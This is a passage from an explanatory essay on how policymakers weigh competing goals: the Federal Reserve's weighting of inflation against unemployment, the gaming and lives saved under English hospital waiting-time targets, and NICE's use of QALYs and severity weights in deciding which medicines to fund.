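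Brayton and colleagues applied the formula to the autumn of 2012, when unemployment was about 8 per cent, inflation was below target and the interest rate was near zero. With equal weights, the best time to start raising the rate was early 2016, three quarters later than in a forecast based on policymakers' own projections. Multiplying the weight on unemployment by ten delayed the start by another three quarters. The effect of such a large change in values was modest, probably because both goals called for low interest rates at the time.

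The choice mattered much more in simulations that staff at the Federal Reserve (2019) prepared that July. Unemployment was below 4 per cent, well under the staff's 4.6 per cent estimate of the natural rate, and inflation was slightly below target. The staff compared equal weights with a version that assigned no loss to unemployment below the natural rate.

| Simulated outcome, end of 2021 | Interest rate | Unemployment | Inflation |
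|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.0% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| No loss from low unemployment | 2.4% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

With equal weights, the Fed would have doubled its interest rate to raise unemployment. About 1.5 million more people would have been unemployed, and inflation would have ended up further from 2 per cent. It is hard to see who would want this outcome, which follows directly from counting low unemployment as a miss.

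The result also depended on the natural rate of unemployment, which is an uncertain estimate. When the staff replaced their own estimate with the Committee's median of 4.2 per cent, the interest rate under equal weights peaked at 3.4 per cent instead of 5.0. The Committee treats such exercises as one input among several, and Brayton and colleagues advise caution in using them.

### "Shortfalls" and "deviations"

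The Committee publishes its aims in words, without a formula. In its first statement of longer-run goals, in 2012, it promised to reduce "deviations" of employment from its maximum level. In August 2020 it changed this to "shortfalls". In the loss function, the change amounts to replacing u − u* with zero whenever unemployment is below the natural rate, so low unemployment no longer counts as a loss in itself.

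The same change appears in formulas that set the interest rate directly. Nidhiri, Papell and Singh (2025), in *Policy Rule Evaluation for the Fed’s Strategy Review*, describe one that adds a percentage point to the rate for each per cent by which output exceeds its sustainable level. In the "shortfalls" version, the rate responds to output only when output is below that level. If inflation is at its 2 per cent target, output is 1 per cent above its sustainable level and the normal interest rate after inflation is 0.5 per cent, the original rule sets the rate at 3.5 per cent and the "shortfalls" version sets it at 2.5 per cent.

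In *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, Jerome Powell (2025), who chaired the Fed until May 2026, gives a factual reason for the 2020 wording, which is that nobody knows the natural rate of unemployment with much confidence. In the late 2010s, employment stayed above mainstream estimates of its sustainable level while inflation remained below 2 per cent. Raising interest rates because of the estimate alone might have put people out of work needlessly. Someone else could support the same wording because they think low unemployment is good. The two would disagree if economists learned to estimate the natural rate accurately.

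In its 2020 statement, the Fed also promised to aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent after long periods below it. Within months, the economy reopened after the pandemic and inflation rose to its highest level in 40 years. The Fed eventually raised its interest rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months.

In August 2025 the Committee dropped both the promise and the word "shortfalls". Powell said people had misread the word as a commitment to ignore a tight labour market. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) instead recognises that employment may at times exceed estimates of its maximum "without necessarily creating risks to price stability". When the two goals conflict, the Committee promises a "balanced approach" that considers the size of each gap and how long it is likely to last. The Committee reaffirmed the statement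 unanimously in January 2026.

Employ America (2025), an advocacy group, had wanted to keep "shortfalls", which it credited with helping the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession. The revision may have changed less than the group feared, since Powell said the Committee still held the view behind the word, and the new text doesn't bring back "deviations". In *Asymmetries in federal reserve objectives*, Kocherlakota (2025) finds evidence in policymakers' published projections that they see a benefit in unemployment below their long-run goal and in inflation below 2 per cent. If so, neither version of the loss function describes them well.

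### How ignoring low unemployment can backfire

Kiley (2024) argues in *Monetary Policy, Employment Shortfalls, and the Natural Rate Hypothesis* that even a society that sees no harm in low unemployment may do better with a central bank that acts as if low unemployment were harmful. Kiley assumes that output averages its sustainable level whatever the bank does, and that expected inflation affects actual inflation.

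Suppose shocks such as changes in the oil price are equally likely to push inflation up or down by 1 point, and each extra 1 per cent of output adds 1 point to inflation. Society dislikes inflation gaps in both directions but dislikes output gaps only when output is too low, and gives both the same weight. Kiley's model then produces these results:

| Central bank's objective | Inflation and output gaps after a bad shock | Inflation and output gaps after a good shock | Society's average loss |
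|---|---|---|---|
| Counts output gaps in both directions | +0.50, −0.50 | −0.50, +0.50 | 0.375 |
| Counts only shortfalls in output | +0.67, −0.67 | 0, +0.67 | 0.444 |

The bank that counts only shortfalls lets output rise freely after a good shock, which keeps inflation on target. After a bad shock, it accepts some extra inflation to protect output. Inflation therefore averages a third of a point above target. Workers and firms come to expect this higher inflation and build it into wages and prices. The next bad shock then does more damage, and shortfalls grow from 0.50 to 0.67.

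The argument extends the economist Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal that society should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. But the argument depends on its assumption about average output. A strong labour market may raise the output the economy can sustain if it draws people into work who then stay and gain skills. Kiley accepts that this could justify tolerating low unemployment.

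### A mandate that ranks price stability first

The European Central Bank's (ECB) primary objective is price stability. BSE Focus' *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* contrasts this with the Fed's dual mandate. Under the EU treaties, the ECB should also support the Union's general economic policies, but only if this doesn't compromise price stability.

A ranking, taken literally, has no k, so the bank would choose Path B for its smaller inflation gap, however high its unemployment. In practice, the ECB aims for 2 per cent inflation over the "medium term", which gives it some discretion. A bank that takes three years instead of one to bring inflation down will usually cause less unemployment, much as a bank with a higher k would.

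The ranking of the two goals also matters less when the problem is a change in demand. If households suddenly spend less, both inflation and employment fall, and a lower interest rate helps raise both. The goals conflict when something like an oil shock raises prices and reduces output at the same time.

*Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* (Debortoli, Kim and colleagues, 2019) finds that the simple loss function that best approximates household welfare in an estimated model should give economic activity a high weight, sometimes higher than that of inflation. One reason is that stabilising activity also stabilises other things that affect welfare. This challenges the view, held by many economists, that stabilising inflation is most of what households need from a central bank. But models of this kind usually represent the whole population as a single typical household, so they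 can't show what happens to someone who loses a job while others keep theirs.

### Who bears inflation and who bears unemployment

Unemployment is concentrated among people who are already worse off. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it averaged 16.0 per cent among Black Americans and 8.7 per cent among white Americans in 2010. By 2019, after a long recovery, the rates had fallen to 6.1 and 3.3 per cent, a drop nearly twice as large for Black Americans in percentage points. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in 2023 that the tight labour market after the pandemic had also raised low wages fast enough to reverse around a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high and low earners.

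Inflation affects almost everyone, but it is harder on people who spend most of their income on necessities. US consumer prices have risen more than 30 per cent since the start of the pandemic, Gulf News reports. Alberto Cavallo and Oleksiy Kryvtsov found in 2024 that the prices of cheaper varieties of food had risen faster than those of expensive ones, which hurts people who were already buying the cheapest. Inflation also shifts wealth from lenders to borrowers. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage repays it in dollars that are worth less, while a pensioner with savings in bonds loses purchasing power.

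Concern for the poor therefore doesn't settle the value of k. Suppose 100 workers each earn $40,000. If prices rise 1 per cent faster than wages for a year, each worker loses about $400, or $40,000 in total. If instead one worker loses a job and lives on half pay from unemployment insurance, the loss is $20,000. The inflation causes the larger total loss, but under Atkinson's formula the job loss is worse if inequality aversion is above about 2. If wages make up half of the gap with prices, the two totals are equal, and the job loss is worse at any positive inequality aversion. The right k depends partly on how quickly wages catch up with prices, which economists can study, and partly on how much weight to give a large loss to one person against small losses to many.

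### Whether unelected experts should choose the weight

The usual case for an independent central bank is that a government facing an election benefits from low interest rates immediately, while the inflation they cause comes later. Yellen (2012), in *Revolution and Evolution in Central Bank Communications*, compares two periods of rising oil prices. In the 1970s the Fed was slow to act, people came to expect high inflation, and reducing it led to the painful recession of 1981 and 1982. When oil prices rose sharply from 2005, people trusted the Fed to control inflation, and it didn't need to cause a recession to do so.

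Congress gave the Fed's governors 14-year terms and allowed their removal only for cause, to protect them from political pressure, as WKNO's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job for now* (2026) explains. President Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. Cook denies the allegation and calls it a pretext for removing a governor who resisted pressure over interest rates. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let Cook stay while the case continues. According to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026), the justices also ruled that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, with an exception for the Fed.

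These arguments support keeping politicians out of monthly interest rate decisions, but they are a weaker reason to let central bankers decide how much unemployment matters. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should not hand major distributional choices to independent agencies. Rogoff's argument doesn't answer this objection because it assumes we already know how much society dislikes inflation and unemployment, which Congress has never specified.

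Central bankers often reply that they have one blunt tool, and that elected governments can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. Unemployment insurance provides part of this compensation. But as with the Kaldor–Hicks test, the reply holds only to the extent that governments actually compensate the people who lose.

Elected politicians could set the goal and leave the interest rate to the central bank. In Britain, the finance minister sets the inflation target, but the Bank of England decides how quickly to return to it. Congress could go further and set k by law, but this might not constrain the Fed much. In the 2019 simulations, lowering the natural rate by 0.4 points reduced the peak interest rate by 1.6 points, so officials could offset a k they disliked by revising their estimate of the natural rate, which nobody can check.

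Fed staff already prepare simulations under several weights, but the Fed normally releases the reports about five years later. Publishing the simulations when it makes a decision would be more useful. Yellen notes that James Tobin and Milton Friedman, who disagreed about almost everything else in monetary policy, both thought such decisions must be open to be legitimate.

The Committee plans to devote one meeting in 2027 entirely to strategy. Ahead of that meeting, outside advisers are reviewing how the Fed understands and responds to inflation. MortgagePoint's *Fed Announces Leadership, Members of Five Task Forces* (2026) names the economists Greg Mankiw, Thomas Sargent and William White as the review's three leaders.

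## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

The British government has judged English hospitals by whether each patient's wait stays within a time limit. This test is simpler than a central bank's loss, which grows as inflation moves further from its target. The best-known limits are four hours for a stay in an emergency department and, until 2017, eight minutes for an ambulance to reach a life-threatening emergency. Both targets led to the manipulation that Goodhart's law predicts when a measure becomes a target, but the four-hour target also appears to have saved lives.

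### The rules and the penalties

Tony Blair's government announced the four-hour limit in 2000. It runs from arrival until staff admit the patient to a ward, discharge them or transfer them to another hospital. Hospitals had to meet the limit for 98 per cent of patients from December 2004, and for 95 per cent from November 2010. The ambulance target dated from 1996 and required crews to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening ("category A") calls within eight minutes.

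In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing star ratings for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this a system of "targets and terror", because managers who missed the key targets faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

Hospitals later faced fines for missing the target. In 2011–12, according to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), a hospital that fell below 95 per cent in any week paid the equivalent of $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, compared with the $140 or so it earned from an average visit. A hospital with 1,000 patients in a week therefore paid nothing if 50 of them stayed too long, but $15,300 if 51 did. In interviews, however, managers and doctors suggested that hospitals aimed for the highest percentage they could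 reach each day.

### What a threshold values

The score is the number of patients who leave within four hours, divided by the number who arrive. Cutting a stay from 4 hours 5 minutes to 3 hours 59 minutes raises it as much as cutting one from nine hours to twenty minutes. Once a patient has passed four hours, further delay doesn't lower the score. If a doctor becomes free when one patient has waited 3 hours 45 minutes and another has waited six hours, only treating the first can raise the score, even if the second is sicker.

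Take two hospitals with 100 patients each.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of stay | 95 patients stay 3 h 55 min, 5 stay 12 h | 90 patients stay 2 h, 10 stay 5 h |
| Share within four hours | 95% | 90% |
| Average stay | 4 h 19 min | 2 h 18 min |

Hospital A meets the target and Hospital B misses it, though nearly everyone would rather be a patient at B. The argument for a threshold is that staff can see which patient is about to exceed it and patients can understand a promise of four hours, whereas a hospital held to an average promises nothing to any particular patient.

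### Altered times and relabelled beds

The official figures improved under the star ratings. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were attending. Some ambulance services had reached only 40 per cent of category A calls in time before the ratings began, and by early 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70 per cent. Waits for planned admissions fell too. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

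Bevan and Hood gathered evidence that some of this improvement was not real. The health inspectorate found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. If crews record their times honestly, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but there was a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine. Services also interpreted the rules differently. They put anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent of emergency calls in category A, and they started the clock at different points.

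Hospital stays bunched just before four hours, though less sharply. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, which kept the crews from answering other calls. Under a separate target, emergency patients had to reach a bed within 12 hours of admission, and inspectors found that hospitals were treating trolleys in hallways as "beds". Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance.

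In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had. People may misremember how long they waited, but the gap is large.

The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report occurred at a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital didn't need to falsify any records to do this, so an auditor could have confirmed every wait it reported for new patients without discovering the harm.

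Because nobody audited the figures systematically, Bevan and Hood relied on scattered inspections and surveys, which found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations examined. They concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

### Fewer deaths under the four-hour target

Gruber and colleagues used the spike in waiting times at four hours to study whether the four-hour target helped patients. They could not compare hospitals with and without the target because it applied to the whole country, and there were no good data on waits before it was introduced.

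A study of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 estimated how long patients would have stayed without the four-hour target. It counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval, fitted a smooth curve to the counts before three hours and after 6 hours 40 minutes, and extended the curve across the gap. By this estimate, the target shortened stays in that window by 21 minutes on average. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner.

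The patients who left during the fourth hour included many who would have stayed longer without the target, and who might have been sicker to begin with. To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers therefore compared the actual death rate with the rate they would expect from the same mix of patients without the target. The death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a 14 per cent reduction, or about one fewer death per 250 patients. After a year the reduction was only 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died from any cause by then.

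The target also led doctors to order more tests and admit 12 per cent more of these patients to wards, but the extra admissions led to no significant increase in treatment. Many seem to have been made mainly to meet the target. The extra admissions raised the government's costs by about 5 per cent, or roughly $43,000 for each year of life gained if the benefit lasted only a year.

Shorter waits probably explain the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most. On days when full wards limited extra admissions, deaths fell by about as much as on other days. The researchers, writing for VoxEU, call this strong evidence but concede that it does not prove causation.

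The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the patients whom staff hurried through were similar to those who still stayed past four hours. The hurried patients were about the same age and equally likely to have come by ambulance, but had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the study understate the lives saved. The second is that the target did not affect anyone outside the window, such as patients who left within three hours. Several checks support this, but the study did not look for harm elsewhere in the hospital, such as to a patient whose operation was cancelled to free a bed. The study also does not measure the full effect of introducing the target, because it estimates what would happen if the deadline disappeared but hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had acquired to meet it.

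The two accounts are compatible. A spike just before four hours can include altered records, pointless admissions and patients whom doctors did treat sooner. Gruber and colleagues checked for alteration by looking at the last digit of each recorded time, since people who invent times tend to favour some digits. They estimated that staff had miscoded under 1 per cent of records. Altered times also couldn't explain any reduction in deaths. On this evidence, the four-hour target probably did emergency patients more good than harm in those years. This conclusion doesn't extend to the eight-minute target, where the evidence of altered records is much stronger.

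### Remedies and what they cost

Replacing a threshold with an average removes the reason to change a response time from 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 59. England made this switch for ambulances in 2017 and also set limits for the slowest tenth of responses. For category 2 calls, which include suspected heart attacks and strokes, the goal was an average of 30 minutes in 2025–26 and is 25 minutes in 2026–27, according to Patient Safety Learning, a charity. But nine responses of 15 minutes and one of 115 minutes average 25 minutes, so someone with a stroke can wait almost two hours while the service still meets its goal. NHS England, which runs the health service, began testing average stays in emergency departments at 14 trusts in 2019, but the four-hour target remained in place.

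A second indicator can protect patients whom the first leaves out. NHS England also counts patients who wait more than 12 hours for a bed, and The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026) reports a record 71,517 in January 2026. This wait is measured from a doctor's decision to admit the patient, so a hospital could shorten the recorded wait by postponing the decision. NHS England therefore also publishes figures for waits of more than 12 hours from arrival. Each additional indicator needs reliable data, and managers must decide which to favour when indicators conflict. The star ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, yet a trust with the top rating could still have a clinical service that Bevan and Hood call "scandalously poor".

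Some patients need more than four hours for medical reasons, such as observation after a head injury. The 5 per cent allowance leaves room for them without anyone having to approve each case, but hospitals can use it for any patient. The waiting-list analysts at Gooroo make a similar complaint about percentage targets for planned treatment, which they say let hospitals park difficult problems "in the remainder". A list of approved exceptions would be more precise, but it would give staff a reason to stretch the definitions.

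Audits can catch false records. In 2002 the Audit Commission made spot checks of waiting-list figures at 41 trusts and found errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. But audits take staff and money, and they would have missed the cancelled eye appointments. Bevan and Hood recommend combining them with in-person inspections and some uncertainty about what the government will measure and when, much as drivers don't know which speed cameras are switched on. A hospital that doesn't know which week will be measured cannot bring in extra staff for it. However, this uncertainty gives managers a less definite goal, and they may regard a penalty as bad luck.

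### Lower targets in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals have not met the 95 per cent standard since 2015. The government set an interim goal of 78 per cent for March 2026. NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) reports a result of 77.1 per cent, the best since July 2021. The goal rises to 82 per cent in 2026–27 and 85 per cent by 2028–29, according to a summary of NHS England's plans by The PSC, a consultancy. In *NHSE's three-year healthcare plan 'offers no meaningful roadmap' to tackle long waits* (2025), the Royal College of Emergency Medicine objected that 85 per cent is still far below the standard and that the plan does little about dangerously long waits.

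A goal that hospitals can reach may motivate them more than one they have missed for a decade. But about 556,000 of the 2.43 million people who came to A&E in March 2026 stayed longer than four hours, and making them wait even longer would not have changed the percentage who stayed four hours or less. Gruber and colleagues studied hospitals that were close to meeting the 95 per cent target, so the target may save fewer lives now.

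### Who comes off the waiting list

For planned care, the government wants 92 per cent of patients to wait no more than 18 weeks, a standard that hospitals last met in 2016. Its interim goal was 65 per cent by March 2026. The monthly figure is the share of cases still on the list that have waited less than 18 weeks, so a hospital can raise it either by treating people who have waited longer or by removing them from the list untreated. If 62 of 100 people on a list have waited less than 18 weeks, removing five of the others raises the figure to 65.3 per cent.

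Removing a patient from the waiting list is often correct, because the patient has recovered, gone private or been listed twice. Paul's *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'* reports that hospitals receive £33 for each patient they remove through these checks, which they call "validation". The King's Fund's *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes* (2026) warns that hospitals may remove people who did not reply to a letter because it never reached them. A fifth of patients say they have received an invitation after the appointment date.

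Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that hospitals recorded only 86 completed cases for every 100 new referrals in May 2025, although the list had been shrinking. The difference comes from "unreported removals", which anyone can calculate from the published figures:

unreported removals = list at start + new referrals − completed cases − list at end

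If a waiting list of 1,000 cases gains 100 referrals, records 86 completions and ends the month at 995, then 19 cases have left without a recorded completion. Nationally, about 245,000 cases a month left this way over the two years to March 2025.

Many of these patients did receive care. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that hospitals report only completions from the current month. If a clerk discovers in May that a patient started treatment in March, the case leaves the list but doesn't count as a completion in May. At least 73 per cent of unreported removals in 2025 involved some outpatient or hospital care, compared with at least 87 per cent of reported completions. Hospitals recorded a reason for only 113,000 unreported removals, probably around 4 per cent of the total, and about half of those were patients who had started treatment. Unreported removals have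 fallen from 17 per cent of all removals before the pandemic to 14 per cent since 2021.

These figures undermine the claim that hospitals are simply deleting untreated patients, but validation still matters because a fairly small increase in unreported removals can turn a rising list into a falling one. The list fell by 29,814 between April and May 2025, about an eighth of a typical month's unreported removals. Sky News reported in February 2026 that non-clinical activity accounted for nearly a fifth of the improvement under the Labour government. Validation mattered more as the March deadline approached. Hospitals reached the 65 per cent goal, but Findlay's *Target hit as unreported removals spike* attributes most of the improvement to validation.

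The list then grew by about 270,000 in six months, to 7.38 million in September 2026, according to COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026). Yet the share waiting less than 18 weeks rose to almost 66 per cent. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) says this happened despite record referrals. But new referrals initially raise the percentage, because everyone who joins the list starts with a short wait.

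In *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation let the waiting-list figures keep their official accreditation but told NHS England to reduce unreported removals and explain them better. NHS England now plans to include these removals in its regular statistics. It would also help to publish how many patients rejoin the list after hospitals remove them, since some will have needed treatment all along.

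## Quality-adjusted life years in decisions on medicines

Choosing which new medicines to buy requires a way to compare their benefits, even when one drug prolongs life by a few months and another relieves migraine. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. If NICE approves a drug, the NHS must by law fund it for eligible patients in England.

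### How a health state gets its value

Patients first describe their health in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three possible answers for each, so it can describe 243 health states. The newer one has five and can describe 3,125.

Researchers then ask members of the public to value these states, usually by a method called time trade-off. An interviewee imagines living ten years in a given state and then dying, and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven, the state gets a value of 0.7. Full health has a value of 1, death has a value of 0, and states that people consider worse than death have negative values. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, researchers interviewed a representative sample of adults about 102 states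 and used a statistical model to estimate the values of the rest.

Multiplying the years a patient spends in each state by its value gives the number of QALYs:

QALYs = Σ (years in a state × value of that state)

Five years at a quality weight of 0.5 therefore make 2.5 QALYs. NICE also discounts future costs and health, normally at 3.5 per cent a year, so a QALY gained ten years from now counts as 0.71 of a QALY today. The examples below leave discounting out.

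### From a price to a verdict

Imagine a new drug for a fatal lung disease.

| | Years of life | Quality | QALYs | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing care | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | £8,000 |
| New drug | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | £60,000 |
| Difference | | | 1.6 | £52,000 |

The drug costs £52,000 / 1.6 = £32,500 for each QALY gained. NICE compares this figure with a threshold range, which was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026 and is now £25,000 to £35,000. A drug below the lower figure normally passes and one above the upper figure normally fails (DIA Global Forum, *NICE Methods Changes*, 2026). Between the two, the committee also considers other factors, such as how uncertain the evidence is. NICE would probably have rejected the lung drug in March 2026, but could approve it now. If the maker cut the price by £12,000, the cost per QALY would fall to £25,000.

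NICE recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, or about 70 a year. The threshold can affect a medicine's price even when NICE recommends the medicine, because a company that knows the threshold can set its price to pass.

### What a QALY counts

The formula counts only health. If two drugs each cost £20,000 and produce one QALY, they score the same even if one also lets patients return to work. NICE's standard method includes costs to the NHS and social services but leaves out lost wages and costs to employers. This omission protects pensioners and people who cannot work, since counting wages would favour patients with well-paid jobs.

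A QALY normally has the same weight whoever gains it. Morrell, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?*, call this the "QALY = QALY" assumption. It gives a cleaner's health the same weight as a banker's, whereas valuing health by willingness to pay would not. But it doesn't give people equal weight, because counting QALYs equally favours saving the young over saving the old, unlike using the value of a statistical life.

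The values of health states come from the public, most of whom have never lived in the states they are valuing. According to *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is*, the main argument for this is that public money pays for the care, so the public should decide what different states are worth. In 2025, NICE held four workshops in which 30 members of the public discussed its methods. Several participants thought the values should come from patients instead, especially for rare conditions.

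### The disability objection

Two people of the same age need a drug that will give each of them ten more years of life. One is in full health apart from the disease, and gains 10 QALYs. The other also has a permanent disability that scores 0.5 on the EQ-5D, and gains 5. If the drug costs £250,000 per person, the first person's treatment costs £25,000 per QALY and the second's costs £50,000. Only the first person's treatment would meet NICE's threshold for cost-effectiveness.

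The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987. The second person is already disadvantaged by the disability, and then loses a claim to life-saving treatment because of it. The values below zero make the problem worse, since keeping someone alive in a state with such a value counts as a loss of health, whatever that person thinks.

NICE appraises a drug for everyone with a condition rather than comparing individual patients in this way, so a wheelchair user with breast cancer has the same right to a new cancer drug as any other patient. This answers the objection when the disability is unrelated to the disease, but not when the disease itself is disabling. If a muscle-wasting disease leaves every patient with a quality-of-life weight of 0.5, the NHS will pay half as much for ten more years of life as it would for a disease that leaves patients in full health.

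Peter Singer and colleagues gave a more philosophical reply in 1995. They asked what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be disabled. Such people would prefer ten healthy years to ten with a serious disability, so they would want the health service to save the life with more QALYs. But this seems to treat a choice between two lives for oneself as if it were a choice between two people. For a disabled person who needs the drug, the alternative to ten years with the disability is death, not ten healthy years.

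Another possible remedy is to ask patients, who often rate life with a long-term condition higher than the public does. Suppose the public values severe arthritis at 0.4 and well-controlled arthritis at 0.8, while patients value them at 0.6 and 0.85. With patients' values, an extra year of life with severe arthritis counts for 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.4. But rating life with severe arthritis higher also reduces the measured benefit of treating it. A drug that brings the arthritis under control gains only 0.25 QALYs a year instead of 0.4, so if it costs £8,000 a year, its cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to £32,000.

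NICE is about to produce a similar effect by updating the values it takes from the public. Its current values come from interviews in 1993 and deduct an extra 0.269 whenever a patient has an extreme problem in any of the five areas. The new values are higher for nearly all patients, with the largest increases for those in the worst health. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past appraisals. The cost per QALY of cancer drugs fell by 11 per cent on average, because an extra year of life in poor health now counted for more. It rose by 61 per cent for non-cancer drugs that improve quality of life without extending life.

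*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), a post for the drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values. NICE regards them as more accurate but accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose access to treatment. It intends to limit this harm by using the flexibility its methods already allow.

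### Alternatives that treat added years equally

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research organisation, reports a measure it calls equal-value life years alongside the QALY. Every year of life that a drug adds counts as about 0.85, the average quality of life in the general population, whatever the patient's own health. Improvements in quality of life during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs. In 2020 Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed another measure, health years in total, which counts each added year as 1 and adds any improvement in quality over the whole longer life.

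The table applies the three measures to ten years of life and a disability valued at 0.5.

| Treatment | QALYs | Equal-value life years | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a non-disabled person | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Saves a disabled person | 5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Saves a disabled person and cures the disability | 10 | 8.5 | 15 |
| Cures the disability of someone who would have lived anyway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

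Both alternatives remove the gap between the first two rows, but each has a drawback. With equal-value life years, the cure adds nothing when the same treatment also saves the patient's life. It can even favour a drug that most patients would not choose, because five more years at a quality of 0.3 count as 4.25, while four more years at 0.9 count as 3.4. Health years in total counts the cure, but then saving and curing a disabled person counts one and a half times as much as saving someone who was never disabled, though both end up with ten healthy years.

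No measure can avoid all these results. If a year with the disability counts as much as a year without it, removing the disability cannot also count as a gain, unless the value of a year depends on how the patient came to have it. The QALY values added years and improvements in health consistently, so saving a disabled person scores lower than saving someone without the disability. I think it is more honest for a health service that will fund only one of the two to publish both figures and state which one determined its decision.

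### Extra weight for severe illness

NICE departs from "QALY = QALY" for some patients. Since 2022 it has given extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions. It measures severity by the future QALYs patients lose to their condition, both as a total and as a share of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, and uses whichever measure gives the higher weight.

| Weight | QALYs lost | Share lost |
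|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 12 | Under 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

A young adult who could expect 22 QALYs but will have only 3 loses 19, so the weight is 1.7. Someone of 80 who could expect 5 but will have 0.6 loses only 4.4, which is 88 per cent of the total, so the weight is 1.2. A patient who loses 10 QALYs out of 15 gets no extra weight. At a weight of 1.7, NICE can in effect pay up to £59,500 for an unweighted QALY. These welfare weights depend on lost health instead of income, and they give some priority to need in a metric that otherwise ranks treatments by gain.

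The weights also create jumps. When the share lost rises from 84 to 85 per cent, the most that NICE will normally pay rises from £35,000 to £42,000 per QALY. People at the workshops found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked for a sliding scale. The weights replaced a rule that favoured life-extending drugs for people with less than two years to live. NICE designed them to take no more health from other patients than that rule had, and did not derive them from a theory of fairness.

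The change left some patients worse off. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) found that 59 per cent of the cancer topics it examined received no severity weight. About a third of those would have qualified under the old rule.

Public support for giving extra weight to severity depends on how researchers ask. Many people at the workshops favoured it from the start. After learning that money for a new drug comes out of other care, many wanted NICE to use the weight rarely, and only for highly effective treatments. Most opposed it for drugs that extend the lives of older people who are close to death.

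Morrell and colleagues asked 905 people in Britain to choose repeatedly between funding treatments for two conditions. Respondents generally preferred treating a curable condition to treating one that kills within two years. But they favoured conditions with no existing treatment, and the estimates imply that they would give up about five QALYs to treat one.

*Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, from the Office of Health Economics, suggests the opposite. Its 990 respondents stated how many people with a milder condition would need treatment to match the good done by treating a given number with a worse one. If treating 17 milder cases does as much good as treating 10 worse ones, the worse condition has a weight of 1.7. Respondents considered a condition severe once patients lost about half their future health, and the weight reached 1.7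 at a loss of about 65 per cent. By that standard, the patient who loses 10 QALYs out of 15 should get the highest weight instead of none. The drug industry's trade body, whose members would gain from higher weights, paid for the study.

Most other research finds some support for giving priority to severe illness, but the size of the weight depends heavily on study design, according to the review *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*. Support for a special rule for the dying is weaker. *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines*, a survey of 3,080 Australians, found no compelling evidence for one. NICE therefore had reason to drop its old rule, but little evidence for the weights of 1.2 and 1.7. A larger study that might provide such evidence is due to report by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

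### What the NHS gives up

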